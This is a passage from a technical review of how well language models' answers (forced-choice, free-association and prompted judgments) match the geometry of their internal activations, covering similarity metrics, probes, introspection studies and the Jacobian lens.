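Three other maps served as baselines. FastText, an older method, gives every word one fixed vector. BERT supplied a vector for each noun in a short fixed phrase. The third baseline, the cross-model consensus, is the average cosine between two nouns over all layers of the seven other models. These are the correlations with a model's own activations, averaged over models, layers and the four kinds of text:

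| Map | Mean correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| consensus of the other models' activations | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| the model's forced-choice answers | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| the model's free associations | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Schiekiera and colleagues write that forced choice recovers roughly 58% of the consensus's alignment with the model. That figure is the ratio of the two correlations (0.43/0.74). The ratio of the squared correlations, which measure shared variance, is about 34%.

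Chance can't explain a correlation of 0.43 over so many nouns. If we shuffled the nouns in one of the maps, the correlation would be zero on average. The 0.43 is also a mean over all layers, so it isn't inflated by picking the best layer. But the correlation varied widely between models. The mean over layers was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9b with the forced-choice prompt and only 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences.

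Most pairs of words have little to do with each other, so a correlation over all pairs depends mostly on unrelated words. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore also compared each noun's nearest neighbours in the two maps. Forced choice recovered 20% of the five nearest neighbours in the activations, compared with 18% for free association, 16% for BERT, 15% for FastText and 51% for the consensus. Chance would give 0.1%, by the formula k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives. All the maps therefore contain information about close neighbours, but forced choice has only a small lead over FastText, a free word list from an older method. With 200 neighbours the lead is larger, at 29% against 21%.

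Schiekiera and colleagues also repeated the analysis within 21 categories of nouns, such as animals, food and feelings, so that broad differences, such as tools versus animals, couldn't inflate the score. Forced choice still did better than free association in 20 categories, and the two tied at about 0.50 for words about quantity. The answers therefore contain some finer distinctions. Agreement for forced choice was higher for frequent words (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37).

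### Why forced choice does better

The two tasks produced almost the same number of answers per noun, 626 and 630 before exclusions, but distributed them very differently. In forced choice, every other noun appears once as a candidate, so a complete row has 626 different words marked out of 4,999. Two rows marked at random would have about 78 marked words in common. Rows for related nouns share more and rows for unrelated nouns share fewer, so the cosine can distinguish many degrees of similarity.

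In free association, a model keeps giving the same few words for each noun. The 630 responses to a noun contained only about 22 different words on average, while each model used about 18,600 in total. Most pairs of nouns therefore have few or no responses in common. If "hammer" shares no response with either "lawyer" or "river", both cosines are zero, and the map can't show which is closer to "hammer". This explains why free association nearly matched forced choice for the five nearest neighbours but was far behind over all pairs.

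Schiekiera and colleagues give this explanation, and one of their checks supports it. When they compressed the free-association table into fewer dimensions, which merges columns with similar patterns, its agreement with the activations improved. The forced-choice results hardly changed.

Part of the gap could also come from the tasks involving different relations between words. In forced choice, the model has to pick the words "most similar or closely related" to the cue, while in free association it has to give whatever comes to mind first. "Leash" is a good association for "dog", but a leash isn't much like a dog. A researcher could separate the two explanations by running forced choice twice, asking for similar words in one run and associated words in the other.

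### Natural sentences and task prompts

The correlation between forced-choice answers and activations was 0.35 when the activations came from natural web sentences and 0.46 when they came from the forced-choice prompt. The natural sentences are the stricter test of the read-out view, because the context-formed view also predicts a match under the task prompt. The natural sentences contain no instruction to compare words, so a match with them requires an arrangement that also exists outside the task. The correlation of 0.35 is evidence that such an arrangement exists, although it corresponds to only 12% of the variance.

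The rise from 0.35 to 0.46 looks like evidence that the prompt forms part of the arrangement. But the baselines, which don't depend on the model's answers, rose by similar proportions:

| Map | Natural sentences | Task prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| forced choice | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| free association | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
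| consensus | 0.57 | about 0.80 | 0.71 |

FastText's vectors can't contain anything that a forced-choice prompt creates inside Llama. If the prompt had formed an arrangement specific to the task, forced choice should have gained more than the baselines, and it gained slightly less. The free-association prompt also gave the same agreement with forced-choice answers, 0.46, as the forced-choice prompt itself. (The consensus row is less informative, because the other models' activations also came from the changed text.)

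A simpler explanation is that the task prompts present a noun on its own, as the maps from answers and word vectors do, while 50 web sentences mix its senses and topics. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest this kind of dilution. It would also fit their finding that agreement peaked about 30% of the way through the layers with the three prompts but 72% with natural sentences. Agreement found with natural sentences is therefore stronger evidence, but the measurement is noisier. A better test would use one fixed, neutral sentence for every noun, which would remove the mixing without introducing the task.

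*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* measured more directly how much an arrangement of concepts depends on context, though it compared activations only with other activations. It used base models, mainly LLaMA3-70B. Each prompt listed example descriptions with the words they define, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". The study recorded the activation vector when the model was about to name the concept, for up to 1,854 concepts. The arrangement after one example correlated at 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and from 24 examples on, the correlation was about 0.97.

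This is good evidence that the arrangement doesn't depend much on which examples the prompt contains. But every prompt asked the model to name a concept from its description, so the study doesn't show whether the arrangement would hold under a different task. The study also didn't build a space from the model's own answers. It did prompt the model to rate concepts on a property, such as the size of animals, but it used the resulting vectors only to predict people's ratings. Comparing those vectors with the model's own ratings would test the read-out view.

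### What other models already predict

The consensus predicts a model's activations much better than the model's own answers do. This is weaker evidence against the read-out view than it seems, because the comparison isn't quite fair. The consensus averages detailed vectors from seven models, while the answers are just picked words. The consensus also comes from the same texts and the same kind of cosine as the activations it predicts.

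Even so, a map computed from one model's answers could resemble its activations only because all such models arrange nouns similarly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images. Schiekiera and colleagues included the consensus to separate this shared structure from what is specific to one model.

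How much the networks share depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* retested the claim with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. Wide networks get higher scores on some similarity measures by chance, and deep ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best. To correct for both, the study shuffled the items many times, repeated the search for the best pair of layers each time, and rescaled the score:

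calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The threshold is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and anything below it counts as zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.10, an observed score of 0.30 becomes a calibrated score of 0.22. After this correction, a widely used measure based on all pairwise similarities no longer rose clearly with the language model's capability (the correlation dropped from 0.86 to 0.45). For a measure of shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The study concludes that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

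*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measure is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length, and then counts how many links two models share. For hammer, saw, snake and lizard, the tree would probably link the two tools, the two animals, and one tool to one animal. More capable models agreed better on these links too, so the shared structure isn't only local.

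They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. If a link has the rescaled lengths D_X and D_Y in the two spaces, it counts for

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

A smaller τ is stricter. When the lengths differ by 1%, the link counts for 0.99 with τ = 1, for 0.37 with τ = 0.01, and for almost nothing with τ = 0.0001. As τ fell, agreement also fell, and capable models lost their advantage. The decline at moderate settings is more informative than the failure at the strictest setting, which requires more precision than anyone would expect from two separately trained networks.

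Both studies compare language models with vision models. Language models trained on similar text probably have more in common with each other, including the distances between concepts, as the consensus correlation of 0.74 suggests. This shared structure makes it hard to attribute a map computed from answers to one particular model. If a model's answers and activations both place hammer near saw, the same answers would probably match the activations of many other models.

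### What the answers add

Schiekiera and colleagues addressed this problem with a regression. They predicted the cosine between a model's activations for two nouns from five measures of the pair's similarity, taken from FastText, BERT, the consensus, the forced-choice answers and the free associations. They fitted the regression on pairs from 80% of the nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs among the other 1,000. No noun appeared in both sets, so the regression couldn't do well by memorising individual words.

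FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9% of the variance in the new pairs. Adding the answers from both tasks raised this to 58.7%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. But the reported gain is 2.2 points from forced choice alone and another 0.2 from free association alone, and rounding can't account for the difference. In a second analysis, which didn't subtract the average vector, the reported gain from forced choice is instead smaller than the difference between the totals, at 0.4 points compared with 1.0. Schiekiera and colleagues repeat the first analysis's figures in their online summary without explaining the mismatch. The safest reading is that forced choice adds about 2 points.

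That is 4% to 5% of the variance that the baselines leave unexplained. The gain from forced choice is small, but it was positive for every model, even in the less favourable second analysis. It was also uneven, with the answers adding 0.159 for Gemma-2-9b on natural sentences. If this figure is an average over layers, like the overall figure, then one of the 32 combinations of model and text accounts for more than a fifth of the total gain.

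For several models, the answers added most when the activations came from natural sentences. This is encouraging for the read-out view, because the task prompt can't produce the match in that case. But the consensus also predicted these activations least well, which left more for any other predictor to explain.

### Swapping the answers

Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that forced choice carries structure specific to each model. The regression doesn't fully establish this, because it controls for other models' activations but not for their answers. All eight models might pick words in a sensible, human-like way, and averaging over all layers of the seven models other than Llama might blur part of that pattern. Llama's answers would then improve the prediction of Llama's activations, but Gemma's answers might improve it just as much.

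A researcher could find out by swapping the answers between models. Here are invented correlations for two models:

| | Activations of model A | Activations of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of model A | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Answers of model B | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On average, the models' answers match their own activations slightly better (0.45) than each other's (0.41). The difference of 0.04 is the part of the agreement that depends on using the right model. If it were zero, the answers would reflect only what the models have in common. We compare averages because model B's activations are easier to match in general, perhaps because they contain less noise. Even model A's answers match B's activations better than A's own.

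Schiekiera and colleagues don't report this test. They have published the answers, and all eight models are open, so the test could be run without asking the models any new questions. The full comparison would take 64 correlations for each kind of text.

A classifier tested whether a model can be identified from its answers. Its input was one noun's similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It identified the correct model 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% of the time with free association, compared with 12.5% by chance. The nouns used for training, testing and comparison were all different, so the forced-choice similarities differ very reliably from model to model.

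But these differences might not come from how the models arrange concepts internally. Suppose one model is more prone to picking the first candidate in the list. Because the lists are in a different random order for each cue, this would add unrelated words to each row and lower all the similarities. A classifier could then recognise the model by its low similarities alone. Swapping the answers would show whether differences between the maps match differences between the activations.

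### How high the agreement could be

Whether 0.43 is low or high depends on the highest correlation the two maps could reach. Measurement noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying structures are identical. The highest correlation possible with that noise is called the noise ceiling.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* shows how much the interpretation of a score can depend on the highest score achievable. Similarities between LLaMA3-70B's vectors predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree with one another, even a perfect model of their shared judgments would have predicted only about 67.7%, so the vectors got a little over halfway from chance to that ceiling. The study also predicted human ratings, and correcting for the ratings' unreliability raised the median correlation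 from 0.82 to 0.87.

For forced choice, the usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of each map's reliability. A fixed prompt gives the same activations every time, so with the task prompt only the answers need correcting:

corrected correlation = 0.46 / √(reliability of the answers' map)

| Reliability of the answers' map | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
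| 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 |

Schiekiera and colleagues report no noise ceiling, so it's unclear which row applies. Repeating the same prompts wouldn't settle this, because the models answered the first forced-choice request for each list without random sampling and would mostly give the same answers again. The map would look almost perfectly reliable, even though a different set of candidates might have changed many of the choices. To estimate the ceiling, a researcher would have to shuffle the candidates into new lists, build a second map, and correlate it with the first. For the activations from natural sentences, comparing the averages from two sets of 25 sentences would show how much of the drop to 0.35 is noise.

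If new lists gave a very different map, the ceiling would be low, and the true match would be closer than 0.46 suggests because noise in the answers would be hiding part of it. If new lists gave nearly the same map, the ceiling would be high, and most of the disagreement between answers and activations would be real. The models would then be answering consistently from something other than the cosines between these vectors.

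The study also tested no base models, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. Nor did it change the models' activations to see whether their answers would change too.

### The choice of distance

So far "the geometry of the activations" has meant cosines between vectors after subtracting their average. Other measures can give the same vectors different neighbours. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that every distance function assumes a particular geometry. Euclidean distance treats all axes and the lengths of the vectors as meaningful, while cosine similarity treats only their directions that way. Mahalanobis distance rescales the axes, usually according to how much the data vary along each.

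Suppose four words have these activations: hammer (9, 1), saw (12, 1), snake (9, −1) and lizard (12, −1). The second number separates tools from animals. The first is large and has nothing to do with meaning. It might reflect how common a word is, for instance. We can compare these activations with the original table of twelve answers, using RSA and four measures of similarity:

| Measure on the activations | Hammer's nearest neighbour | RSA with the answers |
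|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (sign reversed) | snake | −0.14 |
| cosine | saw | 0.92 |
| cosine after subtracting the average | snake | −0.06 |
| cosine after also removing the direction of greatest variation | saw | 0.98 |

The answers and activations are the same in every row. A researcher could report near-perfect agreement or none at all, depending on the measure.

Measurements of real models confirm that the choice of metric matters. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (ICML 2026) compared distances between prompts across the layers of language models. Euclidean distances generally grew with depth, whether the prompts were meaningful, unrelated or made of random tokens, mostly because the vectors got longer. Cosines computed after subtracting the average vector revealed differences in meaning and topic.

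Subtracting the average usually helps because activations tend to share a few large components that carry little information about individual words. In the example it did harm because the irrelevant number varied from word to word. Removing the directions of greatest variation fixes the example, but would lose information if one of those directions carried meaning. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) compares cosine, Euclidean and Mahalanobis measures before and after removing the activations' dominant directions, to show which results depend on each choice.

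The result that matters most for the read-out view is also sensitive to this choice. In the regression by Schiekiera and colleagues, the gain from forced choice fell from 0.022 to 0.004 when they didn't subtract the average vector. Their reason for subtracting it is sound, and the baselines also predicted the activations less well without this step. But the claim that answers reveal something beyond the shared structure depends on this one preprocessing step. The very low agreement for Qwen2.5-7B with natural sentences may have a similar cause. The consensus also recovered unusually few of Qwen's nearest neighbours there (28% of the closest five), which suggests a problem with these vectors, or with how they were measured, rather than with Qwen's answers.

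Different measures may capture different relations between concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* found that cosines between the vectors reflected similarity of meaning, whereas rank correlations between the same vectors reflected both similarity and association. Free association might therefore match activations better under a rank-based measure than under cosine, the only measure Schiekiera and colleagues used.

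One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to weight each direction by its effect on the model's output. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) does this by multiplying the difference between two activation vectors by the matrix of stored token vectors, W, and taking the length of the result:

distance = ‖W(h₁ − h₂)‖

For final vectors, this is the distance between two rows of the logit table. That distance is the same for any two models with the same logits, such as A and B in the hammer, saw and thorn example.

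But this measure makes agreement with answers partly automatic. It ignores whatever doesn't affect the next token, so using it on the final layer means comparing one summary of the outputs with another. The connection is looser in earlier layers because the remaining layers still transform the vectors. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) compared distances and angles between activations with differences between the model's predictions. For texts that ended in the same token, both Euclidean distances and angles matched the differences in predictions more closely in later layers. When the last tokens differed, as they do for "hammer" and "saw", angles became informative in later layers, but Euclidean distances remained largely unrelated to the predictions.

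No single measure is right for every purpose, so a researcher should choose one before seeing the agreement, or report several. Four kinds of text, 32 layers and three measures give 384 comparisons. If the correlations were independent and each varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest would be about 0.06 even with no real agreement. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation from picking the highest would be smaller. The shuffling method from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* can correct for it, provided the researcher repeats the entire search, including the choice of measure, on the shuffled nouns.

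## Where answers and internal states disagree

An overall correlation between two maps doesn't show which properties they disagree on. A model may encode a property without reporting it, so a map built from its answers lacks that dimension. It may also report a property that its processing doesn't reflect, which gives the map a dimension that the activations don't have.

Both errors are easy to produce in the table of twelve answers. Suppose the model encodes that saws cut but answers "no" to "cuts?" for every item. The rows for hammer and saw become identical, their cosine rises from 0.71 to 1, and the axis that separated them disappears. Now suppose the model gives all twelve answers correctly, and we add a fourth question about each item, "is this word surprising in its sentence?" The model answers "yes" only for snake, although it gave snake and lizard the same probability. Their cosine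 falls from 1 to 0.71, and the map gains an axis that separates them.

RSA wouldn't reveal either error. With the invented activations used earlier, the correct table scores 0.92 and both faulty tables score 0.97. Each error makes the two tools as similar to each other as the two animals are, which happens to fit those activations better. To find such errors, a researcher has to test one property at a time, using a measure that doesn't depend on asking the model.

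### Questions about language

Researchers can check a language model's answers about grammar and word prediction against the probabilities it uses to generate text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can read the probabilities of "is" and "are" directly. The researcher can also quote the same words in a prompt, ask what comes next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. The two sets of probabilities would match if the model performed this task perfectly, but they may differ.

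Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on four tasks:

| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items |
| choose the likelier of two last words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" |
| judge whether a sentence is good English | 735 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence |
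| choose the better of two sentences | the same 735 pairs |

The researchers asked each question in three ways. The simple question came just before the sentence, so the model answered close to the text. The instruction made the same request as a command ("Tell me what word is most likely to come next"). The complex question quoted the text first and asked about it afterwards, which put the most words between the text and the answer. They tested three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

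For each item, Hu and Levy subtracted the log-probability of the wrong option from that of the correct one, except in the first task, where they used only the log-probability of the actual last word. They then correlated the values from direct measurement with those from each prompt. The correlation generally weakened as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences, and as the prompt moved from the simple question to the complex one. Direct measurement also performed best in nearly every case. An exception was a small Mandarin test, in which GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence about 60% of the time by direct measurement and 80% when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that the extra Chinese text in the prompt may have helped a model optimised for English.

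They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. So if a map built from answers lacks a dimension, the model may still represent it. The models they tested were small by current standards, though, and received no worked examples. Direct probabilities are also outputs rather than activations, and they too can miss information that the model represents. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) cites research in which classifiers trained on hidden states judged grammaticality better than the model's own sentence probabilities did.

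### Privileged access

When a model's answers do match its probabilities, the match may again reflect only what most models have in common, such as treating "every child have studied" as ungrammatical. Barez and colleagues describe a stronger possibility, the privileged access hypothesis, in which a model that is suitably questioned can draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

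Testing the hypothesis requires swapping answers between models, the comparison missing from the study by Schiekiera and colleagues. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made this comparison for grammar with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For two sentences S₁ and S₂, they computed

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

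and ΔMeta, the corresponding difference between the answers "1" and "2" to a question about the sentences, averaged over both orders. They correlated each model's ΔMeta with its own ΔDirect and with that of every other model. The critical comparison is with a near twin, such as the same OLMo model trained from a different random starting point. If a model has privileged access, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than its twin's.

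The models were accurate by both methods, but the methods agreed poorly about which sentences were correct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25. If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% if their errors were unrelated and on 86.5% with a kappa of 0.25. The correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

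Song and colleagues also found no significant difference between how well a model's answers matched its own probabilities and how well they matched those of its near twins. In a regression that controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. This regression result depends on the assumption that the relationship stays linear up to the end of the scale, since a model's similarity to itself is exactly 1. The comparison with near twins depends on that assumption much less. A second experiment, on word prediction, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, where models could not agree just because they all knew the correct answer.

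Models below 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured directly, but larger ones were more accurate when prompted, so Hu and Levy's finding about performance doesn't extend to all models. The larger models still showed no advantage in predicting themselves, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that one might appear in other settings, such as with larger closed models.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had reported such an advantage after training models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a hypothetical prompt. The models predicted this behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts about it. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for differences between the models. Binder and colleagues also found that the models failed to predict some properties of long replies, and had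 no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway their answers.

Later results are mostly negative. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would behave if a prompt were different, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. The paper notes that earlier studies disagree about predicting the effect of hints, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. That evidence includes concept injection experiments, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's activations and check whether the model reports it.

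Reports of sampling temperature clearly show that a model's answer can come from the wrong source. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a higher value makes the output more random. An earlier study had found that a model could identify its own temperature from a sentence it had just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared these reports with the guesses of other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. Barez and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models judged their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that the reports follow the style of the text. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting. If a researcher added these reports to a table, the resulting axis would represent style, but the researcher might mislabel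 it as temperature.

The read-out view loses less than it may seem if models have no privileged access to their own states, because "are snakes alive?" is a question about snakes. A person can make consistent triplet judgments without knowing how their brain represents tools and reptiles, and a model's answers could likewise depend on an internal arrangement that it can't describe. But the results do undermine questions that ask a model about its own states, and they add to the doubt about whether a map is specific to one model.

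### Emphasis in spoken sentences

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for a gap between a model's activations and its answers about how strongly a reader stresses each word of a sentence. They used recordings of English audiobooks in which software had labelled each word's stress from its pitch, loudness and duration. A three-way task distinguishes unstressed, stressed and strongly stressed words, and a two-way task merges the last two.

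A simple baseline that gives each word its most common label in the training data is right for 62.0% of the words on the three-way task and 80.7% on the two-way task. The best commercial models did slightly worse when prompted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 60.5% on the three-way task, and GPT-4o got 79.7% on the two-way task. GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, did no better on a smaller sample.

These scores alone can't show a gap, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't examine the activations of those models. They made the comparison with Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, by training a linear probe at each layer to predict the labels:

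| Method, all on Qwen3.8 27B | Three-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| prompt without examples | 58.6% | 78.8% |
| prompt with 500 examples | 62.0% | 78.3% |
| probe on the embedding layer | 62.9% | 81.2% |
| probe on the best layer | 66.7% | 82.3% |

The probe on the embedding layer did little better than the baseline. Context hasn't yet affected the vectors at that layer, so the rise from 62.9% to 66.7% comes from information about context. With 500 examples, the prompted model was still 4.7 points below the best probe on the three-way task.

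The probe learned from about 116,000 utterances, while the prompt held at most 500, so the comparison may look unfair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reply that the probe measures the model and that training it doesn't change the model. A probe trained the same way on the embedding layer scored much lower, which partly supports their argument. They also recalibrated the model's answers in case it had just misplaced the boundaries between the three levels, but accuracy rose only from 62.0% to 62.3%.

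The model's answers depended partly on context. When the same word was stressed in one place and unstressed in another, the answers from a prompt with 500 examples gave the stressed occurrence a higher probability of stress 63% of the time. The best probe did so 69% of the time and the probe on the embedding layer 52%, while guessing would give 50%. The answers therefore contained more than half of the contextual information that the best probe found.

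GPT-4o also gave the highest stress level to 81.4% of the words at the end of an utterance, compared with 31.9% in the recordings. The instructions had mentioned that stress tends to fall late in a phrase, but a weaker form of the pattern remained when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed that hint. A map of words built from such answers would blur some real differences in stress and add an axis for position in the sentence.

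Some of the gap probably arises because the models' answers and the labels describe different things. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the answers describe a plausible way to read the sentence aloud, while the labels record how one person read it. When two people read the same text, their three-way labels matched for only 63.8% of the words. A probe trained on the labels can learn the acoustic definition, but a prompted model has to infer it. But asking which words would be longest and loudest didn't help, so better wording may not be enough.

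### Which representations can become words

A model might fail to report a property because only part of its activations can easily affect what it says. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to isolate that part in Claude models. At each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This matrix describes how a small change in the vector at layer ℓ affects the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts to remove effects specific to any one text. Multiplying it by the matrix of stored token vectors gives one direction per token. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens and the space of points built from a few of these directions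 the J-space.

They then recorded vectors for many concepts and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. To test which part the model uses when it reports a thought, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the J-space part for the chosen item with the one for another item, the new item was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, had this effect in 5%. The method selects directions by their effect on output, so some advantage was expected, but it is striking that such a small part of the vector accounts for nearly all of the effect.

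This makes it harder to compare answers with whole activations. Suppose that answers recover the J-space part perfectly, that this part supplies 7% of the similarity between two concepts, and that the other 93% varies independently and just as widely. Similarities measured from answers and from whole activations would then have a correlation of only 0.07/√(0.07² + 0.93²), or about 0.08. Schiekiera and colleagues found 0.43 in other models, so the two parts probably arrange nouns in related ways, if those models' activations can be divided similarly at all. But a low correlation could still occur with faithful answers if they leave much of the activation unexpressed.

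The prompt also affects what enters the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage after being asked for either its next word or that word's part of speech. It predicted an adjective in the first case and answered "adjective" in the second, but the label "adjective" appeared in the lens only in the second. Similarly, no numbers appeared when the model continued a passage with line breaks in the right places, but they did when it had to state the line length. The read-out view and the context-formed view both seem partly right here, because the model had the information available to use under either prompt but put it into a reportable form only when the task required it.

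A model can report one thing while acting on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. This shows that the report and the continuation can depend on different representations of the same fact. It doesn't show how often such a mismatch occurs naturally, because the experimenters caused this one.

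Different query formats may draw on different parts of the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, odd-one-out and multiple-choice answers were barely affected, but summaries and completed analogies became much worse. If this holds more widely, maps built from triplet judgments and from free descriptions could differ without either being wrong. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, says that the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at a time. That would be a reason to ask about one property at a time rather than have the model list everything it knows about an item.

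The lens finds only concepts that have a single-token name, so the model may still be able to use several words to report a concept that the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues also couldn't interpret some of the lens's readings.

### Asking a second model

Researchers can also bypass the model's own answers by giving its activations to a second model that answers questions about them, as in LatentQA and activation oracles. A researcher could record the activation for "snake", ask the second model whether the thing is alive, and repeat this to fill in the whole table. Unlike a list of single tokens, the second model's answers can describe relations and longer phrases.

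However, research from 2025 found that the second model's descriptions may draw on its own knowledge. Suppose the activation contains only the word the first model has just read. The second model can recover the word "snake", use its own knowledge that snakes are alive, and answer "yes". Every answer in the table would be correct, but the table would reflect the second model's knowledge of the four words. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that methods of this kind can produce descriptions with no basis in the activations.

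Barez and colleagues note that starting from a copy of the first model usually works better than starting from a different model. They take this as a sign that a model already encodes much of what is needed to interpret its own activations. But a copy also has the same knowledge about snakes, so it would be especially hard to notice when an answer came from that knowledge rather than from the first model's activations.

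One control is to give the second model the original text instead of the activations. If it answers equally well, the activations have added nothing beyond the text. A stricter test would train two versions of the first model on different invented facts, for example that a "dax" is a tool in one and an animal in the other. The second model would see the same word in both cases, so only the activations could indicate which answer is right.

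### Information that the model doesn't use

If a probe finds information that a prompted answer doesn't reveal, the prompt hasn't necessarily failed, because that information may play no part in the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of a model with a third coordinate that never affected its output, a probe could read that coordinate perfectly. If a feature must be causally relevant, as Barez and colleagues require, that coordinate isn't a feature, so a map that omits it isn't missing one.

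A probe can also learn the task from its training labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave each word a fixed random vector and trained a small neural network on these vectors. The network reads the whole sentence and is more powerful than a linear probe. It reached 66.6% on the three-way task, almost the same as the best linear probe on Qwen, although the vectors contained nothing learned by a language model. The same network reached only 67.8% on Qwen's activations. They therefore base their claims about what the model encodes on linear probes, and they say that a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a concept of stress or can use it.

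The objection is therefore a serious one for the emphasis study, which does not show that Qwen uses information about stress when it writes. A probe may be able to predict stress from Qwen's activations only because they encode grammar and whether information is new, which affect how people read aloud. The prompted model would then be failing to infer stress from what it encodes, rather than failing to report a feature.

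The same objection doesn't apply to Hu and Levy or Song and colleagues, because they compared the model's answers with its own probabilities, which it has to use to generate text. When its answers about grammar differ from those probabilities, the answers fail to reflect something that affects its behaviour. The line-length experiment shows that the model can use information it can't report. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher would have to change that information in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

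## Was the structure created in pretraining?

Suppose a model's answers and its activations gave exactly the same map of hammer, saw, snake and lizard. The match would support the claim that the map exists inside the model, but not that pretraining created it. Both maps are measured after all training is complete and under some prompt, so they would match whether the arrangement came from pretraining, later training or the prompt.

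Besides pretraining, the structure could come from the architecture, from instruction tuning, from training on human preferences, or from examples in the prompt. A researcher can test each source by changing it and keeping everything else the same:

| Possible source | Comparison |
|---|---|
| architecture | the trained model and the same network with random weights |
| instruction tuning, preference training | the base model and the versions saved after each later stage |
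| examples in the prompt | the same questions with the examples removed or relabelled |
| pretraining | versions saved during pretraining, or models trained on altered text |

The strongest evidence that pretraining created the structure would come from training a model on altered text. If a researcher swapped "saw" and "snake" throughout the training text and trained a second model from the same random start, the two words should change places in the model's map of concepts, and only the text could explain the change. But training a model twice is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models that already exist. For example, saved checkpoints show that the low rank of OLMo-1b's logits appears early in pretraining, but this is a property of its outputs in general rather than a map of concepts.

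### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights assigns each token an unrelated random vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so an untrained network is no more likely to place "hammer" near "saw" than near "snake". It might place "baseball" near "baseball glove", because the two names share a word. Any structure beyond such overlaps has to come from some kind of training or from the prompt.

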